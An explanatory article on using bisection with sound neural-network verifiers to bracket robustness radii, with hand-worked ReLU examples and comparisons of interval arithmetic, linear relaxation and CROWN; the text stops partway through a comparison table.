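# Bisection and guaranteed bounds on the properties of neural networks

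## What bisection guarantees, and on what conditions

Bisection locates an unknown number by starting from an interval that contains it, cutting the interval in half, finding out which half contains the number, and repeating with that half. *Convergence Analysis of the Random Bisection Method* (Bouthat, Luneau and Petitclerc, 2026) classes bisection as a bracketing method. A bracket is an interval known to contain the number sought. Bracketing methods are slower than the alternatives, but people still use them because at every step they give two numbers with the target between them.

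Some properties of a trained neural network are also single unknown numbers, such as how far an input can move before the network's answer changes, or how often the network fails on inputs drawn at random from some source. Training sets the network's weights, which determine the first number and, together with the source of inputs, the second, but nobody can read either number directly from the weights. We call such a number a learned quantity. The question is whether two proved bounds can enclose a learned quantity and then close in on it, as bisection does with a root. Bisection itself is very simple, and most of the difficulty is in getting the yes-or-no answers it needs.

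### The algorithm and its proof

If a function $f$ is continuous on an interval $[a,b]$, negative at $a$ and positive at $b$, then by the intermediate value theorem it is zero somewhere in between. Bisection evaluates $f$ at the midpoint $m$. If $f(m)$ is zero, the search is over. If it is positive, $m$ replaces $b$; if it is negative, $m$ replaces $a$. Either way, the new interval is half as long, and $f$ is still negative at its left end and positive at its right.

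Bisection ignores the size of $f(m)$. The University of Arkansas lecture note *Bisection* calls the algorithm "terribly near-sighted" for this reason and treats it as a drawback, since faster methods use the size. For networks it is convenient, because a procedure that returns only yes or no is enough.

Bisection needs only a monotone test, not a function. A monotone test is a yes-or-no question about a number $t$ whose answer changes at most once as $t$ grows. For positive $t$, "Is $t^2$ at least 2?" is such a test, because its answer switches from no to yes at $\sqrt 2$. Gehr's *Advanced Binary Search* treats the whole-number version, where the search stops at two neighbours, the largest number with answer no and the smallest with answer yes. On the real numbers, the halving can continue indefinitely because no two numbers are neighbours.

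The guarantee is an invariant, a statement that holds before the first step and that each step preserves. Let $t^*$ be the point where the answer switches, so that the answer is no for every $t$ below $t^*$ and yes for every $t$ above it. Write $[a_n,b_n]$ for the interval after $n$ steps. At every step, the answer is no at $a_n$ and yes at $b_n$, so $t^*$ lies in $[a_n,b_n]$.

After every step, the answer is no at the left end of the bracket and yes at the right end. For $n=0$, this is the assumption that the search began with a valid bracket. Suppose it holds after $n$ steps, and let $m$ be the midpoint. If the answer at $m$ is yes, $m becomes the right end, and if it is no, $m$ becomes the left end. The other end doesn't change, so the claim holds after $n+1$ steps and, by induction, after any number of steps. A point with the answer no cannot lie above $t^*$, and a point with the answer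 yes cannot lie below it, so $t^*$ lies between the two ends. The University of Utah's *The Intermediate Value Theorem* uses the same induction for a continuous function to prove the theorem.

Each step halves the width, so after $n$ steps it is

$$b_n - a_n = \frac{b-a}{2^n}.$$

The intervals are nested, each inside the one before, and their widths shrink to zero. The nested intervals theorem, proved briefly in Portland State University's *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I 3rd Edition*, guarantees that closed, bounded intervals of this kind have exactly one point in common. The left ends never decrease and never pass a right end, so they converge, and the right ends converge by the same argument with the directions reversed. Because the widths shrink to zero, the two limits are equal. For a monotone test, the common point is $t^*$, since $t^*$ is in every interval. For a continuous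 function, it is a root, because the value of $f$ there is a limit of both negative values and positive values, and so must be zero.

The width formula also gives the price in advance. To reach a width of at most $e$, the search needs

$$n = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{b-a}{e} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten halvings take the interval $[0,1]$ to a width of $1/1024$, or about 0.001. Twenty take it to about a millionth. Every three further decimal digits cost ten more questions, so if a search on a network is expensive, the expense is nearly always in the single question.

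Bisection cuts at the midpoint because the target may lie in the longer piece, and a midpoint cut makes that piece as short as possible. *Optimal sequential and parallel search for finding a root* shows that, for a function known only to be continuous, no method can guarantee narrowing the unit interval to a width below $(1/2)^n$ with $n$ evaluations. Bouthat and colleagues found that if the cut falls uniformly at random instead, and the root is equally likely to be anywhere, the interval shrinks on average to two thirds of its length per step. Ten such cuts leave an average width of about 0.017, some eighteen times what ten halvings leave.

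### Four conditions

The proof assumes that the first bracket is valid, the answer at every step is correct, the target lies on a single ordered line, and the answer changes only once along that line.

Bisection's guarantee depends on the starting interval containing the target. Suppose the target is 3 and someone searches $[0,1]$. Every test returns no, the left end moves up, and after ten steps the search returns roughly $[0.999, 1]$. It gives no warning because binary search, as Gehr notes, never evaluates the test at the two original ends and takes their answers as given. An end that never moved during the search is therefore worth testing. Conversely, if a function has two simple roots in the interval, its signs at the ends agree, and bisection cannot start even though the interval contains roots.

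A sign change guarantees a root only if the function is continuous on the interval. The function $1/x$ is negative at $-1$ and positive at $1$, but it is never zero. The College of Staten Island's *Bisection Method* runs a root finder on it and gets back 0, the point where the function jumps from minus infinity to plus infinity. Bisection on a monotone test does not need continuity, because it is looking for the point where the answer switches.

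A wrong answer does more damage than a bad start and is harder to detect. Suppose the target is 0.3 on $[0,1]$, and the program returns no at 0.5, where the right answer is yes. The bracket becomes $[0.5,1]$, which excludes the target, and no later step can recover it because bisection only discards parts of the bracket. If the next nine answers are right, they are all yes, and the search ends with $[0.5, 0.501]$, exactly as narrow as after a run with no errors. A run with no errors and a target of 0.5003 would even produce the same ten answers. The width depends only on the number of steps, so a narrow interval is no evidence that the answers were right.

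Rechecking the answers at the two ends of the final bracket is a partial remedy. With a monotone test, if the no at the left end and the yes at the right end are both correct, the target lies between them, even if other answers in the search were wrong. There is no need to recheck the whole search, and rechecking 0.5 would have exposed the mistake above. This remedy requires some way of getting a trustworthy answer. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson write in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that plain bisection "will fail almost surely" with noisy measurements.

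Bisection requires the candidates to lie on an ordered line, a condition that is easy to overlook. On a line, the answer "too low" eliminates half the candidates, but in a plane it doesn't determine which half to keep. Bisection can still be used on networks with thousands of inputs, because the size of an input change is a single number even if the change has thousands of components. However, each answer about a given size has to cover all of those components.

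The remaining condition is a single crossing, and bisection still guarantees something without it. Netty van Gasteren and Wim Feijen, whose argument appears in Academia Sinica's *A survey of binary search*, pointed out that binary search does not require a sorted list. They thought the usual comparison with looking up a word in a dictionary was a major educational blunder because it hides this. If the answers at the two ends differ, the answer at any point in between must differ from one of them, so there is always a half whose ends have different answers. The search therefore ends at a place where the answer changes, though there may be others.

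Benjamin (1987), in *The Bisection Method*, worked out which root bisection finds when a continuous function has an odd number of simple roots, $2N-1$, placed at random. Counting from the left, it finds the even-numbered roots with probability zero. If the function starts out negative, bisection keeps a negative value at the left end of the bracket and a positive one at the right, but at an even-numbered root the function goes from positive to negative, so a small bracket around that root alone would have the wrong signs. If the roots are independent and uniformly distributed, bisection finds each odd-numbered one with probability $1/N$. It therefore finds the first of three roots half the time, and the first of nine one time in five. When the goal is the *smallest* $t$ at which something goes wrong, bisection can return a narrow bracket around a later crossing, and this error always makes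 the result look safer than it is.

### Networks and verifiers

A trained neural network is a function with fixed weights that maps input numbers to output numbers. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a common design, each hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each result. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. These layer operations are all continuous, so the scores are continuous functions of the input, and their graphs consist of flat pieces joined at kinks.

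The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The answer is right while the margin is positive, so the margin changes sign when the answer goes from right to wrong. Because the margin is continuous, one could bisect on it directly.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the trouble. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two classes A and B, of which A is always correct, and three ReLUs:

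$$\text{score}_A = 0.2 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.15), \qquad \text{score}_B = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.45).$$

The margin is 0.2 at $x=0$, falls to zero at 0.1, stays negative until 0.2, is positive from there to 0.7, and is negative after that. We count the network as failing wherever the margin is zero or negative. Bisection can test whether the network fails *at* $t$ or whether it fails *anywhere from 0 to* $t$. Six steps of each search follow.

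| Step | Fails at t? | Bracket | Fails anywhere from 0 to t? | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 0.5: no | [0.5, 1] | t = 0.5: yes | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | t = 0.75: yes | [0.5, 0.75] | t = 0.25: yes | [0, 0.25] |
| 3 | t = 0.625: no | [0.625, 0.75] | t = 0.125: yes | [0, 0.125] |
| 4 | t = 0.6875: no | [0.6875, 0.75] | t = 0.0625: no | [0.0625, 0.125] |
| 5 | t = 0.71875: yes | [0.6875, 0.71875] | t = 0.09375: no | [0.09375, 0.125] |
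| 6 | t = 0.703125: yes | [0.6875, 0.703125] | t = 0.109375: yes | [0.09375, 0.109375] |

Every answer in the table is correct, and both final brackets have width 1/64. The search on single points closed in on 0.7, a real crossing, but missed the failures between 0.1 and 0.2. The search on whole ranges closed in on 0.1, where the failures begin. Its test is monotone for any network, however many times the margin crosses zero, because a failure between 0 and $t$ is still in the range when $t$ grows.

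Checking whether the network fails at $t$ takes one run, but checking whether it fails anywhere up to $t$ involves infinitely many inputs. Establishing that it does fail can still take little computation, since a single failing input is enough. Establishing that it doesn't requires a proof, because running the network on finitely many examples leaves other inputs unchecked.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a statement, such as "the margin is positive", and tries either to prove the statement for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region for which the statement is false. It is sound if it never reports a false proof or a false counterexample, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Neither property implies the other, and neither is enough to make a verifier useful. A program that always returns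 "unknown" is sound but never reaches a verdict, while one that always returns "proved" is complete but reports false proofs.

Bisection needs a sound verifier for its bounds to be correct, and a complete one to ensure that it can keep narrowing them. If the verifier is sound, every verdict is correct, so the bracket contains the true value. If the verifier is incomplete, it may return "unknown" at the midpoint, in which case the current bracket is still valid but the search can't discard either half.

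### Three kinds of number

People attach numbers to networks on very different grounds, and a bracket is only as good as the weaker of its two ends.

A certified bound is one proved from the network's weights and stated assumptions. In the small network above, the margin starts at 0.2 and changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$ on each of its straight pieces. It therefore cannot reach zero before $x=0.1$, so 0.1 is a certified lower bound on the first failure. A quicker method ignores the pieces and adds up the sizes of the weights, $2+4+4=10$. This gives a lower bound of $0.2/10=0.02$, which is also certified but five times too small. Certified bounds are often loose in this way, but they are still valid.

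A confidence bound is computed from random samples by a procedure that errs with at most a stated probability. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently from some source and the network gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were 0.3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because $0.997^{1000}$ is just under 0.05. The tester can therefore report a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs from that source, and the network may still fail on a small fraction of them.

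A heuristic estimate has neither a proof nor a stated error probability behind it. The small network's failures begin at 0.1, but when it is tested at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it fails only at 0.75 and 1. A reasonable person might guess from these results that failures begin around 0.6. The failure at 0.75 does give a certified upper bound, since it proves that the first failure comes no later than 0.75. For a lower bound, the five runs prove only that the network is right at 0.

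## Bracketing a network's robustness radius

The one-input network in the last section could fail in only one direction. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, one for each pixel or colour value, and each can increase or decrease. To measure the whole change with a single number, researchers usually take the largest change to any one input, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of size 0.01 may alter every pixel, but none by more than 1% of the range.

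The robustness radius is the largest amount by which a given input can change, in any way, with the network's answer provably staying the same. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) call it the critical epsilon in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. It depends on both the network and the input, so a classifier has a separate radius for each image it classifies correctly.

Many evaluations skip the radius and test a single size of change fixed in advance, but which network looks more robust can depend on the size chosen. In tests by Bosman and colleagues, one digit classifier was provably right on all the images considered at size 0.012, and another on 93%. At size 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%.

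### Why the test is monotone

Let $B(e)$ be the set of all inputs within distance $e$ of the original input $x_0$. The yes-or-no question for bisection is whether $B(e)$ contains a counterexample, which is an input that the network gets wrong. If $e$ is smaller than $e'$, then $B(e)$ is a subset of $B(e')$, so any counterexample in $B(e)$ is also in $B(e')$, and a proof that $B(e')$ contains no counterexample also covers $B(e)$. As $e$ grows, the answer can change from no to yes, but never back.

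As with the ranges in the one-input example, this holds however irregular the network is. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) states a more general lemma, that anything impossible for a region of inputs is also impossible for any smaller region inside it.

A proof at $e$ raises the lower end of the bracket to $e$. A counterexample can lower the upper end to the counterexample's distance from $x_0$. That distance may be less than $e$, so the upper end sometimes drops by more than half the bracket.

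The first bracket is also easy to get. The lower end is 0, since the network is right on $x_0$ itself, and the distance from $x_0$ to any input that the network gets wrong can serve as the upper end. Checking either takes one run of the network. If no such input is known, the search can look for an upper end by trial. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does this for transformers, the design behind large language models. Its search starts with 0 and 0.01, increases the upper end exponentially until the safety check fails, and then bisects for a fixed number of steps. It returns only the lower end, which has been proved safe. The upper end is less reliable because a failed check may mean only that the verifier found no proof.

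### A two-input network by hand

Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose margin is

$$g(x_1,x_2) = 1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At $x_0=(0,0)$ the margin is 1.2, so the answer is right. Now let each input change by at most $e$. If both ReLUs are positive, $x_2$ cancels and together they subtract $2x_1$, which is at most $2e$. If only one is positive, it subtracts $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, again at most $2e$. If neither is, they subtract nothing. The lowest margin in $B(e)$ is therefore $1.2-2e$, and the network reaches it at $(e,0)$, among other points. It hits zero at $e=0.6$, so the radius is 0.6. (At exactly 0.6 the margin is zero, which counts as a failure here, so strictly speaking the network is safe for every size below 0.6.)

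Bisection from $[0,1]$ goes as follows.

| Step | Size tested | Lowest margin | Verdict | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | proof | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.3 | counterexample | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.05 | counterexample | [0.5, 0.625] |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.075 | proof | [0.5625, 0.625] |

In the table, the upper end always moves to the size tested. If the verifier had returned the point $(0.65, 0.1)$ at step 2, the upper end could have moved straight to 0.65, because the margin at that point is −0.1 and the largest change is 0.65.

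Each verdict needs to cover the whole square of allowed changes. If only $x_2$ moves, the margin is $1.2-|x_2|$, and the first failure comes at 1.2, twice the true radius. If only $x_1$ moves, and only downwards, the network never fails. Bisecting along one of these lines could therefore give a narrow bracket that is correct for that line but does not contain the true radius. The failure at 1.2 still gives a valid but loose upper bound on the radius.

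### Exact distances for a tiny digit classifier

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran this search on a real but very small classifier. It had three layers of 24 units each and correctly read 97% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as images of 784 grey pixels. Their verifier was Reluplex, an early program that is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. At the time, such programs could handle networks of a few hundred units.

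The experiment used ten images and targeted each of the nine wrong digits for every image, for a total of 90 runs per setting. Each run looked for the nearest input that the network would classify as the target digit, so an image's radius is the smallest of its nine distances. The initial upper end of the bracket came from an attack, a search that follows the slope of the network's scores towards a nearby misclassified input but isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one. Bisection with Reluplex then narrowed the bracket to less than 0.001.

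With size measured as the largest change to any pixel, 38 of the 90 runs finished on the original network. On a copy that had gone through adversarial training, in which the training examples include inputs altered by an attack, 81 of 90 finished. When size was measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, the counts fell to 6 and 64. Reluplex handled the absolute values in that sum by adding a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

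On the finished runs for the ordinary network, under the largest-change measure, the attack found misclassified inputs at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The search improved on the attack by an average of about 12% per run, and by nearly the same amount for the adversarially trained network. In many runs the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, because the attack had followed the slope into a local minimum. The attack was therefore a decent heuristic on this network, at least for the finished runs. The 52 unfinished runs give only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the attack may have done worse there.

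Researchers had mostly judged defences such as adversarial training by whether known attacks failed, but a failed attack gives no lower bound on the radius, and later attacks had broken many of these defences. Carlini and colleagues had lower bounds, and compared the 35 runs that finished on both networks. With adversarial training, the average distance to the nearest misclassified input rose 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. Because the bounds are proven, no future attack can overturn this gain. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest misclassified input was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases are also a weak guide to the gain on larger networks, because they include only those Reluplex could finish, on a network with 72 hidden units.

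### Two hundred candidate radii

Bosman and colleagues did the same kind of search on a larger scale. They took 12 networks that classify digits from the verification literature, and the first 100 training images and first 100 test images of MNIST. They kept only the images that each network classified correctly, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched 200 candidate radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour of processor time per query.

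Ordinary bisection on 200 candidates needs at most eight queries if every query returns a verdict. But it has to wait for each verdict before choosing the next size, and some queries take an hour or never return one. Bosman and colleagues therefore used *k-binary search*, which cuts the bracket into $k+1$ equal parts and tests all $k$ cut points at once.

With $k=2$, the program runs queries at two sizes $a<b$. A proof for $b$ also covers $a$, so the program cancels the query at $a$. If it finds a counterexample for $a$ first, that also answers the query at $b$. After a proof at $a$ or a counterexample at $b$, the bracket shrinks, the slower query keeps running, and a new query starts at the midpoint of what is left. This relies on the monotone test. It also wastes some work, so the theoretical maximum for $k=2$ is 11 queries instead of eight.

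The table gives the results for the training images, from the measurements of Bosman and colleagues. Times are averages per network and image.

| Queries at once | Maximum in theory | Average used | Most used | Processor time | Elapsed time | Time-outs | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.68 | 74 | 2.8 h | 2.7 h | 119 of 14,547 | 5,643 of 14,547 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.78 | 19 | 3.5 h | 1.9 h | 191 of 13,516 | 131 of 13,516 |
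| 8 | none given | 28.51 | 54 | 7.6 h | 1.2 h | 1,677 of 32,646 | 86 of 32,646 |

Running two queries at once cut the waiting time by about a third and raised the processor time by a quarter. Running eight cut the wait further, but the search used more than twice as many queries, and the program cancelled almost half of them partway. The lower bounds were the same in all settings.

The averages exceed the theoretical maximum for both $k=1$ and $k=2$. The theory allows for at most one missing answer per search, and Bosman and colleagues conclude that this assumption is unrealistic for neural networks. The failure counts suggest that the $k=1$ search exceeded the maximum because it had to replace many crashed queries. Nearly 39% of its queries ran out of memory, and without them the average drops from 12.68 to about 7.8, just under the maximum of eight. These crashes are strange, because queries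 run one at a time each had more memory available than queries run in parallel. The crashes also make the lower query count for $k=2$ poor evidence that it is the better strategy.

A missing answer affects the result only if it falls between the largest size proved safe and the smallest size with a known counterexample. The distance between those two sizes, called the verification gap, then stays wider than one step. With $k=2$, this happened for 61 of the 2,301 pairs. For the other 2,240, the search determined the radius to within 0.002.

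Results were much worse on larger image networks, even though Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and had won several annual verification competitions. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), with candidate radii 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. On a CIFAR-10 network without convolutions, the verifier reached no verdict at any radius for between 30% and 62% of the test images, depending on how they had trained the network. On the larger of two GTSRB networks without convolutions, after adversarial training with a strong attack, 85% of the images had undecided queries inside the bracket, and the average gap was 0.029, or more than seven steps.

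Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, were hard to verify even on handwritten digits. For one of them, every test image had undecided queries inside its bracket, and the average gap was 0.036, or eighteen steps. For the convolutional traffic-sign networks, some lower ends stayed at zero. These brackets are all valid, but one with a lower end of zero shows only that the network is right on the original image, which one run of the network had already established.

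### Why a few queries can cost hours

Bisection needs only eight queries, but each one can take a long time to answer. In the experiments on the 12 digit classifiers with $k=2$, a query took about 18 minutes of processor time on average, and all the queries together took 8,132 processor hours, or about eleven months on a single core.

A query takes a lot of computation because the network can behave differently in each part of the region. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the 72 hidden units of the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used allow up to $2^{72}$ combinations, about five billion trillion. The network is linear and easy to analyse within any one combination. A verifier can rule out most combinations many at a time, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

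Bisection also makes this worse, because it moves towards the sizes that are hardest to verify. In the two-input network, the lowest margin at size 0.5 is 0.2, so a verifier that underestimates it by 0.1 can still prove safety. At 0.5625 the lowest margin is 0.075, and the same error makes the proof fail. At the next midpoint, 0.59375, the margin would be only 0.0125.

Counterexamples similarly become scarce as the size of the allowed changes shrinks toward the radius from above. In the square of allowed changes, 24% of the points fail at size 1, 11% at size 0.75 and only 2% at size 0.625. For a network with two inputs, random sampling can still easily find a counterexample when 2% of the points fail. With 784 inputs, the failing share near the radius can be far smaller, and a verifier may have to search for a long time before it finds a counterexample or rules them all out. The step count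 from the last section weights all queries equally, but in practice the last digit of a radius tends to take more computation than the first.

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern. The study tried 20 sizes in steps of 0.02, then moved towards the boundary from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query hit its one-hour limit. Many queries hit that limit, particularly where the answer changes from robust to not robust. The runs by Carlini and colleagues fit this pattern too. A starting bracket of $[0, 0.042]$, the average for their finished runs on the ordinary network, needs only six halvings to get below 0.001, but more than half of all runs on that network never finished. Runs on the adversarially trained network started from wider brackets and needed about eight halvings, but finished far more often.

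Results conflict on whether adversarial training makes a network easier to verify. Carlini and colleagues found that it did, while Bosman and colleagues found that it made verification harder. On one digit classifier, time-outs were 59 to 69 times as frequent after adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues suspected that their adversarially trained network might be easier to verify because fewer of its ReLUs switched between the original and the altered image, but they found no significant difference in the number that switched.

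Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) offer a partial explanation in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They verified two digit classifiers with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, at the same size of change. Verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the network trained to optimise a provable bound and 136 seconds for the one trained adversarially. About 121 ReLUs could be either on or off within the region in the network that was faster to verify, compared with about 546 in the slower one. So the number of undecided ReLUs predicts verification time much better than network size does, and the training method strongly affects that number. Whether adversarial training itself speeds up or slows down verification probably depends on the network, the verifier and the sizes of change the search has to test.

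Bisection also repeats some work. When it tests 0.75 and then 0.625, the second region lies inside the first, but an ordinary verifier reuses nothing from the first query. Elsaleh and colleagues' program records combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out, and their lemma guarantees that these stay ruled out in any smaller region. In the two-input example, the query at 0.5625 could reuse the combinations ruled out at 0.75 and 0.625, but not those ruled out at 0.5, because that region is smaller. Across three tasks, including the radius search, Elsaleh and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.9 times, which saves time but doesn't change which networks are practical to verify.

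### Minimising the distance directly

Since the radius is the distance to the nearest counterexample, one can also skip the yes-or-no questions and minimise that distance:

$$\min_{x',\,e}\; e \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_j - x_{0,j}| \le e \ \text{ for every input } j, \qquad g(x') \le 0.$$

Tjeng and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU that could be either on or off gets one such variable. The two-input network has four combinations of ReLU states. With both ReLUs on, the condition $g\le 0$ becomes $2x_1\ge 1.2$, and the smallest possible $e$ is 0.6. With only the first on, the condition becomes $x_1+x_2\ge 1.2$, and the smallest $e$ is again 0.6. By symmetry, it is also 0.6 with only the second on. With both off, the margin is 1.2 and no counterexample exists. The minimum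 over all four cases is therefore 0.6, which is the exact radius, whereas four rounds of bisection left a bracket of width 1/16.

On two small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. This is only limited evidence against bisection, because they took the Reluplex timings from an earlier paper, and much of their own speed came from a tighter description of each ReLU and from settling the states of as many ReLUs as possible beforehand, which would speed up yes-or-no queries too. They also note that a program for fixed perturbation sizes can find minimum distances by binary search. With exact distances, they could check how close the certified lower bounds from faster, incomplete methods came to the true minimum. Under the largest-change measure, the best of those bounds was less than half the true minimum, so a network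 that is safe up to 0.1 would have had a certificate for only about 0.05.

Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) make a cleaner comparison in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, because they keep the underlying verifier the same. They modified Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to minimise directly, and called the result MarabouOpt. It stores the nearest counterexample found so far. For each part of the problem, it computes a lower bound on the distance to any counterexample there, and it drops the part if that bound is no smaller than the distance to the stored counterexample. This single search replaces a series of what Strong and colleagues call "expensive and overlapping calls", and it ran faster than bisection with Marabou. MarabouOpt did better than the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues on some problems and worse on others, with no overall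 winner.

Direct minimisation also brackets the radius. The distance to the nearest counterexample found so far is an upper bound, and the smallest distance not yet ruled out in the remaining parts of the search space is a lower bound. As with bisection, these bounds are valid even if the program runs out of time. Bisection settles one size completely before trying the next, whereas a minimiser can tighten either bound at any point in the search.

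Direct minimisation requires access to a verifier's internals, or a network that fits into a mixed-integer program, whereas bisection treats the verifier as a black box. Bosman and colleagues chose bisection for that reason, and it let them switch to α,β-CROWN when their first verifier could not handle convolutional networks. For a network that only one verifier can process, bisection may be the only option.

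For small networks, exact radii can also be used to test verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) solves one mixed-integer program for each wrong class and takes the smallest result as the radius. No counterexample exists at any perturbation size below that radius, so a verifier that reports one is faulty, provided that the optimiser computed the radius correctly. Such a fault would put the upper end of a bracket below the true radius.

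## How a verifier answers one bisection query

At each step of bisection on a robustness radius, the verifier checks whether the network misclassifies any input within distance $e$ of the original. For the two-input network in the last section, we could answer from a formula, because the lowest margin over the square of allowed changes was exactly $1.2-2e$. Nobody can read off such a formula for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so most verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below for any input within distance $e$.

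If the lower bound is positive, the region is safe. If it is zero or negative, the region may still be safe, since the bound may be too pessimistic. The verifier then has to tighten the bound, find a counterexample or return "unknown". Many verifiers run an attack before computing the bound, because attacks take little compute.

The two-input network is small enough to use for comparing the main ways of getting a bound. Its margin is $1.2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, both inputs range from $-e$ to $e$, and the true radius is 0.6.

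### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie in $[-e,e]$, then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie in $[-2e,2e]$. A ReLU turns that range into $[0,2e]$. The margin subtracts two such numbers from 1.2, so it is at least

$$1.2-2e-2e=1.2-4e.$$

This is positive while $e$ is below 0.3, so interval arithmetic certifies half of the true radius.

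The first ReLU reaches $2e$ only at the corner $(e,e)$, and the second only at $(e,-e)$. No input reaches both maxima, but interval arithmetic adds them anyway because it does not track that both ranges depend on the same $x_2$. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the error tends to grow with depth, but the method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

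### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU by straight lines in its input, which preserves the information about shared inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least zero the ReLU is always on, and if $u$ is at most zero it is always off. In both cases it is already a straight line and nothing is lost. If $l<0<u$, the standard bounds, as Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe them, are

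$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1.

In the two-input network $l=-2e$ and $u=2e$, so the upper line is $(z+2e)/2$. Adding it up for both ReLUs gives

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+2e}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2e}{2}=x_1+2e\;\le\;3e.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, the margin is at least $1.2-3e$, and the certified radius rises to 0.4.

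The remaining error comes from the kink. At $(e,0)$, each ReLU outputs $e$ for input $e$, but the upper line gives $1.5e$. The relaxation overestimates each of the two ReLUs by $0.5e$, which adds up to the difference between $3e$ and the true $2e$.

One can also bound several ReLUs together. Here the inequality

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\;\le\;x_1+e$$

holds everywhere in the square, as one can check for each combination of on and off. It gives a margin of at least $1.2-2e$, which is exact. Such joint bounds are expensive to find for a whole network, so Shmuel and Katz generate them only for a few ReLUs, which they pick by rules of thumb, and use single-ReLU lines for the rest. With this change Marabou, the verifier that Strong and colleagues had modified to minimise distances, solved 49% more queries on digit classifiers and took 17% less time.

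### CROWN

The two-input network has one layer of ReLUs, so a single substitution was enough. CROWN, a method from 2018, handles deep networks by repeating the substitution at each layer, working backwards from the margin.

CROWN starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, because a low value there lowers the margin, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a lower bound on the margin as a weighted sum of the inputs to those ReLUs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs. CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's own inputs remain, then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum lowest. Terms can cancel at every stage, as $x_2$ did above.

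The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN first needs a range for every ReLU's input. It computes these ranges by running the same backward pass from each ReLU, layer by layer. A loose range in an early layer gives a worse upper line, which loosens the ranges of all later layers.

The slope $\alpha$ made no difference in the two-input network, because both ReLUs have negative weights and only the upper lines were needed. It matters when a ReLU adds to the margin. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z/2$ with $z$ between $-1$ and $1$ has a true minimum of 0. The lower bound is $-z/2$ with $\alpha=0$ and $z/2$ with $\alpha=1$, and both can fall to $-0.5$. With $\alpha=0.5$ the two terms cancel and the bound is 0. An extension called α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time.

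### Splitting into cases

Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound but incomplete. At $e=0.5$, the first size that bisection tests on the two-input network, both return "unknown" although the network is safe. Treating each ReLU separately as on or off gives the four cases from the last section. The network is linear in each case, so no ReLU has to be relaxed, which removes the error. The lowest of the four bounds is $1.2-2e$, so this method certifies every size below the true radius of 0.6.

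| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies up to | Bound at 0.25 | Bound at 0.35 | Bound at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | $1.2-4e$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
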